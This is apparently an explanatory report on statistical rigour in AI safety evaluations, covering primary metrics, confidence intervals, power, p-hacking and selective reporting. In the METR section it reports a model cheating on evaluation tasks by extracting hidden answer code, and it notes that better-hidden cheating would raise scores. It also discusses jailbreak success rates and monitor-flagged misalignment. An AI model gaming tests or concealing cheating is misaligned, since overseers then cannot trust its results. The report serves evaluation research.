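# Pre-specified Primary Metrics and Held-out Test Sets in AI Safety Evaluation

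## What a safety evaluation claims and how the claim can go wrong

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does, or could do, something dangerous, such as helping a user build a weapon, breaking into a computer system or deceiving the people who supervise it. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, the safety document that accompanies the release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run them. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), regulators have begun to treat the results as their main empirical basis for oversight decisions.

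An evaluation yields many numbers, and people can choose among them. Medicine and machine learning each developed a safeguard against this. Medical investigators name in advance the measurement on which a trial's conclusion will rest; the equivalent in an AI evaluation is a primary metric. Machine learning researchers keep some test material, called the held-out test set, away from everyone who trains or tunes the system. According to Kaur, early drug approvals relied on the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and the failures that followed, including thalidomide, led to the modern requirement for preregistered trials of adequate size.

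### The parts of an evaluation

An item is one test case, such as a prompt or a task for an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps). A run is one attempt by the model at one item. A grader (a program, another model or a person) scores each run, and a metric turns the scores into one number. An evaluation suite is a collection of items with a common purpose. Terms vary between laboratories. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task" and a run a "trial".

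Items and runs need separate names because a model can refuse a request in one run and comply with the same request in the next. This variation also means that the same set of runs can give very different results depending on the metric. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task in 75% of runs. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in three runs is about 98%.

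Confusing items with runs can undermine a published result. Kaur points to the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 held-out prompts produced an answer more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. A claim about deployment should use the rate per answer, because users receive answers, and readers cannot calculate that rate from the card.

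The example used throughout the rest of this report is a developer that wants to know whether its new model is safer than the previous one. The developer sends both models the same 500 harmful requests, one run each, and computes ten metrics from the graded answers. The simplest metric is the share of requests the model complied with. Others might measure how severe the harmful answers were, or the compliance rate within one subject area. Suppose the new model's true rate of harmful compliance is 10%, meaning that it would comply with one in ten requests over an endless supply of requests like these. The developer does not know this figure and runs the evaluation to estimate it.

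### Estimates, comparisons and thresholds

The developer could use the 500 answers to support an estimate ("the model complies with 10% of harmful requests"), a comparison ("it complies less often than its predecessor") or a threshold claim ("its rate is below the level that requires extra safeguards"). Each kind of claim needs different evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains all three kinds.

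Readers of an estimate always need to know what population it describes. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult conversations drawn from real use and named the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within policy, as the primary metric. It also warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic, because it had built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly. Likewise, the 10% in the running example describes requests like the 500, which are a tiny and unusual part of what users type.

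Comparing two models avoids some of this trouble because both are tested on the same hard items. OpenAI concluded that Astra performed on par with or better than the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, across its safety evaluations. But a comparison depends on two uncertain numbers rather than one, and the difference between them is often small.

Threshold claims carry the most weight because an action follows from them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach it is to find and develop working exploits, without human help, for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems. Since this definition is in words, somebody has to decide which metric, at which value, meets it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was at this level. On September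 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. The August wording matters because inconclusive evidence leads to more caution if a developer must rule danger out, but to no action if somebody else must prove it.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that a network of ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union, agrees that evaluators need to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. The network also considers uncertainty estimates critical, but it does not ask evaluators to name one metric in advance.

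### How chance enters a result

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating an evaluation's items as a random draw from a vast, unseen population of possible items. The evaluator wants to know about the population but sees only the draw. Sampling error is the difference between the two that arises by chance. In the running example, the expected number of harmful answers is 50 out of 500, but another draw of 500 requests could easily give 43 or 58. About 95 draws in 100 would give between 37 and 63 harmful answers, or 7.4% to 12.6%.

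A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty around an observed result. If the developer observes 50 harmful answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7.4% to 12.6% (a later section gives the formula). If the evaluation were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for random variation in sampling. The true rate can fall far outside it if the grader mistakes harmful answers for harmless ones or if the test requests differ from those that real attackers send.

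Some developers do publish such margins. In its August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported that the model gave harmless responses to 98.76% (±0.29 points) of policy-violating requests, compared with 97.27% (±0.43 points) for Claude Opus 4. The margins let readers see that the two ranges do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

Now suppose that in the running example the new model complies with 42 of the 500 requests and its predecessor with 58, or 8.4% against 11.6%. That looks like a reduction of more than a quarter. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were in truth equally safe. Here it is about 0.09: two equally safe models would produce such a gap, in one direction or the other, in roughly one evaluation out of eleven. By convention, researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the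 p-value is below 0.05, and this one is not. (The p-value is not the probability that the models are equal, which is a common misreading.)

A test of this kind can produce a false positive, which means it finds a difference where none exists. With the cut-off at 0.05, about 5% of comparisons between equally safe models will produce a false positive. The test can also produce a false negative by missing a real difference. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, so a test with 80% power has a 20% chance of missing an effect of that size.

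Power always refers to a particular size of effect. Suppose the predecessor's true rate was 5%, so that the new model's 10% is a doubling. With 500 requests for each model, the developer would detect the change about 85% of the time. If the predecessor's true rate was 8%, the figure drops to about 20%. Both calculations treat the two models' answers as independent. Miller shows that comparing the models item by item usually gives more power, because the same items tend to be hard for both. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022), a paper on machine translation, explains that power also depends on the number of judgments and on how much single judgments vary. An evaluator can therefore work out before the test how small a difference the test can detect.

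According to Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, the dominant practice is to report one score per model and declare the higher one better. Chandrahas reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Miller makes the same point with two invented models. "Dreadnought" beats "Galleon" on two of three evaluations, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and loses the third by 2.5. Only the 2.5-point loss is statistically significant, so counting wins would pick the wrong model.

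### False alarm and false reassurance

Most researchers hope to find an effect, but a developer that tests its own model for danger usually hopes for a null result, meaning no sign of a regression or dangerous capability. Weak tests often produce null results even when a problem exists. Using too few test items therefore improves the developer's chance of reporting that nothing is wrong, whereas a drug company that tests too few patients reduces its chance of showing that its drug works.

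Suppose the predecessor's true rate is 8% and the new model's is 10%, so the new model is worse. With 500 requests, the developer will find "no statistically significant regression" about four times out of five. With 100 requests, that rises to more than nine times out of ten, because a smaller test is more likely to miss a real difference.

The phrase "not statistically significant" deserves suspicion whenever it stands alone. OpenAI writes of Astra's results on harmful image inputs that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". That may well be correct, but readers also need to know how large a regression the test could have detected, which the lack of significance alone doesn't tell them.

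The problem is much worse for rare behaviours. Kaur calculates that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has 22.6% power to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and HarmBench, with 400, has 18.7%. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Kaur assumes these harm rates rather than measuring them, and the paper is a single-author preprint, but the arithmetic is standard.

Large samples help distinguish real differences from chance. OpenAI simulated Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Two equal models would rarely differ that much by chance. On 500 such tasks, the expected number of flags would have been below one for either model. A later section covers the further difficulty that arises when evaluators see no failures at all.

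Whether a false positive or a false negative is more dangerous depends on the claim. If the developer tests for a regression, a false positive is a false alarm that causes a delay or needless safeguards, while a false negative is false reassurance that may lead to the release of a dangerous model. If the developer tests for an improvement ("safer than its predecessor"), the false positive gives the false reassurance. A strict significance threshold is therefore cautious when testing for an improvement but permissive when testing for a regression.

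How much evidence is enough depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Kaur works through the case of a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. This regulator should approve the release only if the evidence shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of a hundred. The asymmetry comes partly from testing itself, because evaluations can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one (Grey and Segerie, 2025, *Safety by Measurement*).

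Laboratories have an incentive to make their models look safe, while outsiders can have an incentive to make them look unsafe. Grey and Segerie warn of "safetywashing", in which laboratories present gains in capability as gains in safety. Campaigners for stricter rules get more attention from alarming numbers, and companies that sell testing benefit when existing tests look inadequate. Kaur works for the research arm of a security-testing vendor, though Kaur's paper also defends current benchmarks as adequate for common harms. If an evaluation reports ten metrics, a developer can accurately quote the best result and a critic can accurately quote the worst.

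They will often have the material for it. When Anthropic compared Claude Mythos 5.1 with Claude Mythos 5 in September 2026, it described the results of its standard safety evaluations as "mixed". With results like these, the verdict depends on which metric counts, and four problems follow:

- If people choose the main metric after they have seen all ten, they can choose the one that favours the conclusion they wanted.
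- If the developer has already tuned the model on some of the 500 requests, or if published requests have leaked into its training data, as Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* cautions, a good score may not carry over to new requests.
- If evaluators test ten metrics and treat any significant result as a finding, the chance of at least one false positive is well above 5%.
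- If they use too few items or runs, they can miss a real danger and report its absence.

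## What makes a metric primary

Naming a main metric in advance only helps if the name identifies exactly one number, and most names in common use don't.

### Endpoints in clinical trials

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. In a clinical trial, an endpoint is a measurement meant to reflect what the drug does, such as deaths, strokes or a pain score. The international guideline ICH E9 (1998) covers trial statistics in general. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more detail on trials with several endpoints in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). The FDA asks companies to specify in advance every primary and secondary endpoint and every analysis that will test them.

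A primary metric is the one that the evaluation's main conclusion is based on. In the running example, it might be the share of the 500 harmful requests that the model complies with. The other nine metrics are then secondary. They can help explain the main result or give a reason for another evaluation, but they cannot replace the primary metric once the results are known. If the compliance rate stays level while the average severity of the harmful answers falls, the developer has not shown that its model is safer, though it can test the drop in severity in a later evaluation.

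Co-primary metrics are two or more metrics that must all come out favourably. FDA describes them as suitable when an effect on each of several clinical features is critically important. They make a false claim of success less likely and a missed success more likely. If two independent metrics each have 80% power, the chance of passing both is only 64%. Some trials instead require success on only one of several primary endpoints, which makes false claims more likely. A later section covers the corrections for this.

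A composite metric combines several outcomes into one number, such as the share of answers with any policy violation, so it needs only one statistical test. But the FDA advises carefully examining the choice of components and the effect on each. A related kind of metric combines several criteria within each patient. The FDA explains that in trials of donor islet cells for type 1 diabetes, a patient may count as a responder only if a long-term blood sugar measure is normal and episodes of low blood sugar have stopped. Similarly, an evaluator could count an agent's run as safe only if the agent refused the harmful step and truthfully reported what it had done.

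### What "attack success rate" leaves open

Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, usually reports an "attack success rate". In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran one attack against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in six set-ups that a competent researcher might have used. The set-ups differed in details such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model. The success rate was 71% to 85% in the five set-ups with a system message (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and 47% in the one without.

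Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*, therefore treat any change of component, including the prompt template, as a different system. But even with the system fixed, the developer in the running example could report very different figures from the same model:

- **Which items?** Suppose the model complied with 50 of the 500 requests, and the developer drops 100 requests that the model always refuses because they seem too easy. The rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. Beyer and colleagues found papers that used as few as 40 or 50 prompts from larger sets, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers had selected them.
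- **How many attempts?** If every request has a 10% chance of success per run, an attacker who tries each one ten times will succeed at least once on 65% of them. If the model always complies with 50 of the requests and never with the other 450, ten attempts still succeed on only 10%. The one-run rate is the same in both cases.
- **Average or worst case?** The 50 harmful answers could be spread evenly over ten subject areas with 50 requests each. Or 41 of them could fall in one area, whose rate would then be 82%.
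- **Which grader, and what cut-off?** A grader might score answers from 1 to 5 for how much they would help an attacker. If 50 answers score 3 or more but only 15 score 4 or more, the rate is 10% or 3%.
- **What happens to invalid runs?** Suppose another 40 runs crash or return nothing. The rate is 10% if the developer counts them as harmless, 10.9% if it drops them and 18% if it counts them as harmful. Refusals need a rule too, because some answers open with a refusal and then help anyway.

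Agents add a further choice, which is how to score a run in which the model cheated.

### METR and the cheating runs

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). Its metric was the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

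METR's estimate depended heavily on what it did with those runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's existing rule determined which figure to compare with earlier models. Without it, someone could have argued after the fact for 11.3 hours to make Sol look harmless, or for 270 hours to make it look alarming.

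But the rule could not make 11.3 hours a good measurement of what Sol can do. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so scoring the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting the run as a success is no better, since finding the answer key is a different skill from doing the work. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that carry the most information. The standard rule also relies on detection, so a model that hid its cheating better would get a higher score.

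METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The time horizon had in effect stopped being the primary metric. An evaluator could plan for this by stating in advance that it will report no estimate if reasonable treatments of cheating differ by more than, say, a factor of three. It could also make the cheating rate a secondary metric, since METR counted cheating among the model's undesirable propensities.

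### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the goal as well as the moves. It measures general capability rather than safety, but it shows how much a well-specified metric can still leave open. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the scoring in unusual detail. The score for each level is a human baseline number of actions divided by the model's number, squared, so a model that takes 100 actions when the human baseline is 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. A cap keeps a two-action exploit in a 20-action level from distorting the score for the whole game.

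In September 2026 the foundation nevertheless published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it remembers. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

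In July, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI had criticised the standard set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest messages when the history grew too long. Turning on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is reasonable because few people will use a model that loses its earlier reasoning after every action.

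The April version of ARC Prize's paper had already ruled out harnesses for official scores, because early tests had shown how much hand-built help could distort the results. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. Under a strict reading of the rule, 62.7% is the official score. But the rule also let models use whatever their providers run behind the API, the interface through which customers' software reaches a model, and OpenAI's two features are API settings. The features also contain no knowledge of the puzzles, and ARC Prize wanted to exclude help that did.

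Before the Astra results, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet told OpenAI that general settings are acceptable if they are available to every API user, but that harnesses built for the benchmark are not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He conceded that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

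A fixed rule determines which scores can be compared. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the model's 99.9% score in its opening paragraph. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that score was widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

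Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model deliberates, also affected the score. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of effort, and both headline figures are the best of six. The Standard harness gave scores as low as 17.5%. At maximum effort, the two harnesses gave 62.7% and 98.6%. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so part of the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% may be chance. Its testing policy caps the cost of such a run at $10,000, yet every Astra run in its table cost over $17,000. The specification should include a budget, because a larger budget may raise a model's score.

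Which score to prefer depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator comparing companies' models has good reason to prefer the score from the common interface, but one estimating what an attacker could do with a model should prefer the higher score, because the attacker can turn on the same settings.

### Choosing a primary metric

The choice of primary metric should start from the decision the evaluation will inform and the threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. The success rate within fifty attempts is a better primary metric than the single-attempt rate if the concern is a determined attacker who will try a request fifty times, but the single-attempt rate is better if the concern is ordinary users who stumble on harmful advice.

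In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should assess what people can do with a model's answers, not just the answers themselves. They propose a primary metric called the harmful capability uplift ratio, which divides the performance of people who have the model by that of people who have only conventional tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and they give 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. A later section describes a randomised trial in biology that makes this kind of comparison between groups.

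This metric is close to the actual concern, but a ratio has weaknesses. A rise from 1% to 5% gets the same score as a rise from 18% to 90%. And if nobody succeeds without the model, a single success with it makes the ratio infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. In a small study, this can easily happen by luck. If the true unaided success rate is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 unaided participants will succeed. The difference between the two rates would be a useful secondary metric.

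The developer also needs to say whether higher or lower is better and what value would change the decision. "We will measure deception" specifies neither. The metric also has to be sensitive to differences near that value. A score of 99.9% leaves little room to detect further improvement, and a compliance rate measured on 500 requests can't distinguish a rate of one harmful answer in 10,000 from a rate of zero.

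It also helps to know what value the metric would take if nothing were wrong. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents treat people differently when only the name on a profile changes. In an early draft, they divided the spread of scores across six groups by the difference between two repeated runs, and took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity. They later proved that six groups with no disparity would give a ratio of about 2.25, because six random numbers tend to spread out more than two do. For a similar reason, their primary measure of decisions is now how often decisions differ between pairs of groups, rather than how often the six groups do not all get the same decision.

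Finally, a metric should not reward a useless model. A model that refuses everything has a compliance rate of zero, so the developer also needs to test requests that are clearly harmless. Beyer and colleagues approve of "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" but not of a request for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. A test that counts refusal of the second request as an error penalises caution that the developer may want.

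For the running example, a full statement could read:

> The developer will draw 500 harmful requests at random from its pool, 50 from each of ten subject areas, and send each request once to the new model and once to its predecessor. Both models will run with the system message and default settings that users get. A fixed version of the grader will score each answer from 1 to 5 for usable harmful content, even if the answer opens with a refusal. A score of 3 or more counts as compliance. The developer will repeat any run that crashes or returns nothing. If the repeat also fails, the run counts as compliance for the new model and as refusal for the predecessor. The primary metric is the new model's compliance rate minus the predecessor's, and lower is better. The developer will call the new model safer only if the whole 95% confidence interval for this difference is below zero. As a co-primary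 condition, the 95% confidence interval for the new model's refusal rate on 500 clearly harmless requests must also be entirely below 5%. All other metrics are secondary.

The rule for failed runs is meant to make the developer's hoped-for claim harder to support. If the models comply with 42 and 58 requests, as in the earlier example, the difference is −3.2 points, with an interval of roughly −6.9 to +0.5, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. The interval includes zero, so the developer could not call the new model safer. It also could not call the model "no worse", which is a different claim and would need its own margin. An evaluation of agents would also need a definition of cheating and a rule for scoring it.

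### Hard cases

Suppose the new model complies with 38 requests and its predecessor with 62. The interval is now entirely below zero. But two of the new model's 38 harmful answers contain complete instructions for making a nerve agent, while all 62 of the predecessor's are mild. An average over items hides this difference. Giving severe answers more weight doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on the weight chosen. The new model looks worse if a nerve-agent answer counts for more than 13 mild ones, and better if it counts for fewer. Testing the severe answers separately would have little statistical power, because if two equally safe models produced two such answers between them, both would come from the same model about half the time.

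The FDA's guidance has a category for "clinically critical endpoints too infrequent for use as a primary endpoint". An AI evaluation should probably handle similarly critical but rare answers with a separate stopping rule, under which a single such answer blocks the claim of improvement until someone has investigated it, whatever the primary metric shows.

Other harms trade off against each other. A model that is stricter about drugs will give less help to people who want to make them, but it may also refuse to tell a parent the symptoms of an overdose. Co-primary metrics work well if the developer would not accept a decline in either. But a model that cut dangerous compliance by 90% would still fail if it narrowly missed the limit on refusals, even though many people would consider that a good trade. If the developer is willing to make that trade, it should say in advance how many extra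 refusals it would accept for each harmful answer prevented, since statistics can't determine that number.

A composite metric can mislead when its mildest component is also its most common. Suppose the predecessor violates policy in 50 of 500 answers, of which 45 are insults and five give help with weapons. The new model produces 25 insults and ten answers that give help with weapons. The composite rate has fallen by 30%, while the more dangerous component has doubled. The developer could report the components alongside the composite, but the headline figure would still be misleading. A metric meant to inform a decision about weapons is better without insults.

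### Reporting a profile instead

Cases like these lead some people to doubt that one metric should dominate. Safety has many dimensions, and different readers face different decisions. A single target also gives developers a reason to optimise for it at the expense of everything else. Ackerman and colleagues note that leaderboards commonly average scores into one overall ranking and suggest that this "may be too simplistic". Their software can show how systems compare on every metric side by side.

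The best argument for a profile of metrics is that disagreement between them can be informative. Morla and colleagues examined 7,909 decisions by four models in hiring, lending and medical triage. They measured how widely scores spread across six groups and tested whether the groups' results differed consistently. Using either measure alone would have missed something. In two combinations of model and test condition, the spread was wide, but the test found no consistent ordering of the groups. In four hiring combinations, the spread was unremarkable, but the test found a small, consistent shift, with names coded as white and male scoring lowest.

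All of this is a good reason to publish every metric, and naming a primary metric doesn't prevent that. But a release decision is yes or no, so someone must decide how much each metric counts. Without a rule fixed in advance, they will do this after seeing the results. Readers will do the same, as the coverage of Astra's two scores showed. A profile with no primary metric is fine when no decision or claim depends on the results, for example in early research on how a model behaves.

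A developer could also write a decision rule for the whole profile, such as releasing the model only if it passes on all ten metrics. This is legitimate, but it makes all ten metrics co-primary. If the test on each metric had 80% power and the tests were independent, a model that was truly good enough on all ten would pass only about 11% of the time.

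## How choices made after seeing results distort them

Suppose the developer in the running example had fixed none of its rules in advance. It could set the grader's cut-off at 3 or at 4, keep or drop the 100 requests that the model always refuses, and count failed runs as harmless, count them as harmful or exclude them. These choices alone give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 ways to calculate a compliance rate from the same 500 answers, and a competent evaluator could defend most of them. The system card will report only one rate, and if the developer picks it after seeing all twelve, it can publish the lowest without readers being able to tell.

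Psychologists call the open decisions in collecting, analysing and reporting data "researcher degrees of freedom". Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists about thirty of them, including the model version and the rule for retrying failed requests. Vaccaro argues that AI research is especially exposed to distortion from these decisions because researchers can try many versions of an experiment quickly and cheaply. Running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, while a psychologist would have to recruit and pay more participants.

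### Fishing, forking and stopping

Deliberate fishing is the easiest practice to recognise. Someone tries one analysis after another until one gives the result they want, then reports only that one. Researchers also call this p-hacking, because the goal is usually a p-value below 0.05.

*The Garden of Forking Paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) points out that an honest researcher who runs a single analysis can have the same problem. Suppose the developer reads the new model's harmful answers and notices that several explain how to pick a lock. It reasonably decides that this advice is harmless and drops those requests. If the predecessor had given most of the lock-picking answers, the developer might never have thought about them. The developer ran only one analysis, but the results determined which one. A p-value is only valid if the developer would have run the same analysis whatever the answers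 had been.

Outcome switching means replacing the main metric after seeing the results, for example by leading with a fall in severity when the compliance rate has barely changed. Readers who never saw a plan can't tell that this has happened.

Optional stopping means checking the results as they arrive and stopping when they look favorable. Suppose the two models are equally safe, and the developer tests for a difference after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 requests, stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. The developer will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time, instead of 5% with a single test. A developer that hopes to find no difference can stop early, while the sample is still too small to show one.

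People can also choose which model, prompt or grader to report. A developer may train several versions of a model and publish the results of one, and a critic may try fifty jailbreaks and publish the one that worked. The choice of grader can matter as much. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade six models on 400 harmful requests with twelve versions of the grading instructions. The measured rate of harmful answers varied by up to 24.2 percentage points. According to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), jailbreaks written in less common languages ranked first under one grader, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under another, with 2.7%.

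### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose the developer trains ten variants of its new model, all with a true compliance rate of 10%, and tests each on its own draw of 500 requests. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or about 1.3 points. The ten measured rates will therefore scatter around 10%, and the developer publishes the lowest. On average, the published rate will be better than the true one by

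> the expected maximum of N standard normal draws × the standard error

where N is the number of variants, and a standard normal draw is a random number from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Variants tested | Expected maximum | Apparent gain with 500 requests each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.5 points |
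| 50 | 2.25 | 3.0 points |

The best of ten identical variants, each with a true rate of 10%, will show a rate of about 7.9% on average. If the developer tested that variant again on 500 new requests, its expected rate would be 10%. If the developer compared its best variant with an equally safe predecessor that it had tested once, it would find a statistically significant improvement about one time in seven, rather than one time in forty with only a single variant.

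Larger samples reduce the effect of this luck. With 5,000 requests per variant, the best of ten looks only about 0.65 points safer than it is. The effect is also smaller if the developer reuses the same 500 answers and varies only the analysis, because the ten rates then tend to be correlated.

The variants may really differ. If their true rates have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the same as the sampling noise, the best variant will look about 2.9 points safer than the average one, and about half of that gain will be real. Picking that variant for release is then sensible, but it is a mistake to publish the score used to select it as an estimate of how safe it is.

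Testing on more requests doesn't correct the bias from choosing a lenient grader. The 24-point range in Zhang's experiment comes mostly from the graders' instructions rather than from chance, so someone who picks the most lenient of twelve graders gains about as much with 50,000 requests as with 500.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a public leaderboard that measures general quality rather than safety. It ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In data collected from the site between January and March 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies were testing many unreleased models under false names. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. A company could publish the score of one variant and withdraw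 the rest.

To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models scoring in between. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals of the two identical models overlap, so the gap is noise. This is correct, since the intervals are roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 points for each score and makes a gap of 17 unremarkable. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can keep the better of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. By the formula above, it would gain about 6 points on average from two identical models.

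The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 points from testing twenty. These figures can't both be right, since testing more variants should increase the gain. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread, and so mixes real differences between variants with luck.

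The operators' argument is stronger. For the best of ten variants to gain 100 points, the variants' scores would need a spread of about 65 points. That is six times the standard error of the Aya scores, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants. But 11 points may be too low for models with fewer votes. If every score were as uncertain as those of the two Aya models, the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 25 points. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since the operators run the leaderboard and most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

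LMArena's strongest argument is that users keep voting after a model's release, so a lucky score doesn't last. Under Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score remains preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. This corrects for luck, but readers still can't tell how many variants a company tried, because Arena allows several private variants and shares their results only with the company. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish all of these results. In a typical safety evaluation, the developer tests the model on a fixed set of requests before release. No new votes follow, so a lucky score stays in the system card.

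### One question, 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro tested how far such choices could change a result in an experiment on anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number mentioned beforehand. Vaccaro crossed nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gives 2,430 specifications. Vaccaro then calculated an anchoring index for each, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move towards it. In people, the index is typically between 0.3 and 0.6.

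The results ranged from below zero, which would mean the anchor repels estimates, to above 1. Depending on the specification, a researcher could have reported that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the reverse. A researcher could even have made a selected result look robust, because there are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, and a paper on three that happen to agree would look like a successful replication.

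Vaccaro calls the experiment illustrative, and the range probably overstates how far most researchers could shift a result and still have it accepted. Each question counts as a separate specification, while a normal study would average over all five. Some of the spread may also be a real finding, since one model can be more prone to anchoring than another. Vaccaro doesn't report how many runs each specification had or what share of them fell in each part of the range, so the extremes could partly be noise. The experiment is good evidence that a selective researcher would have many results to choose from, but it doesn't measure how often researchers select results this way.

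### Whether such results carry over to another model

A result that someone found only by searching for it will often disappear when somebody looks again. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested this on two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, for 100 pairs in which the later day was lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a false finding whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

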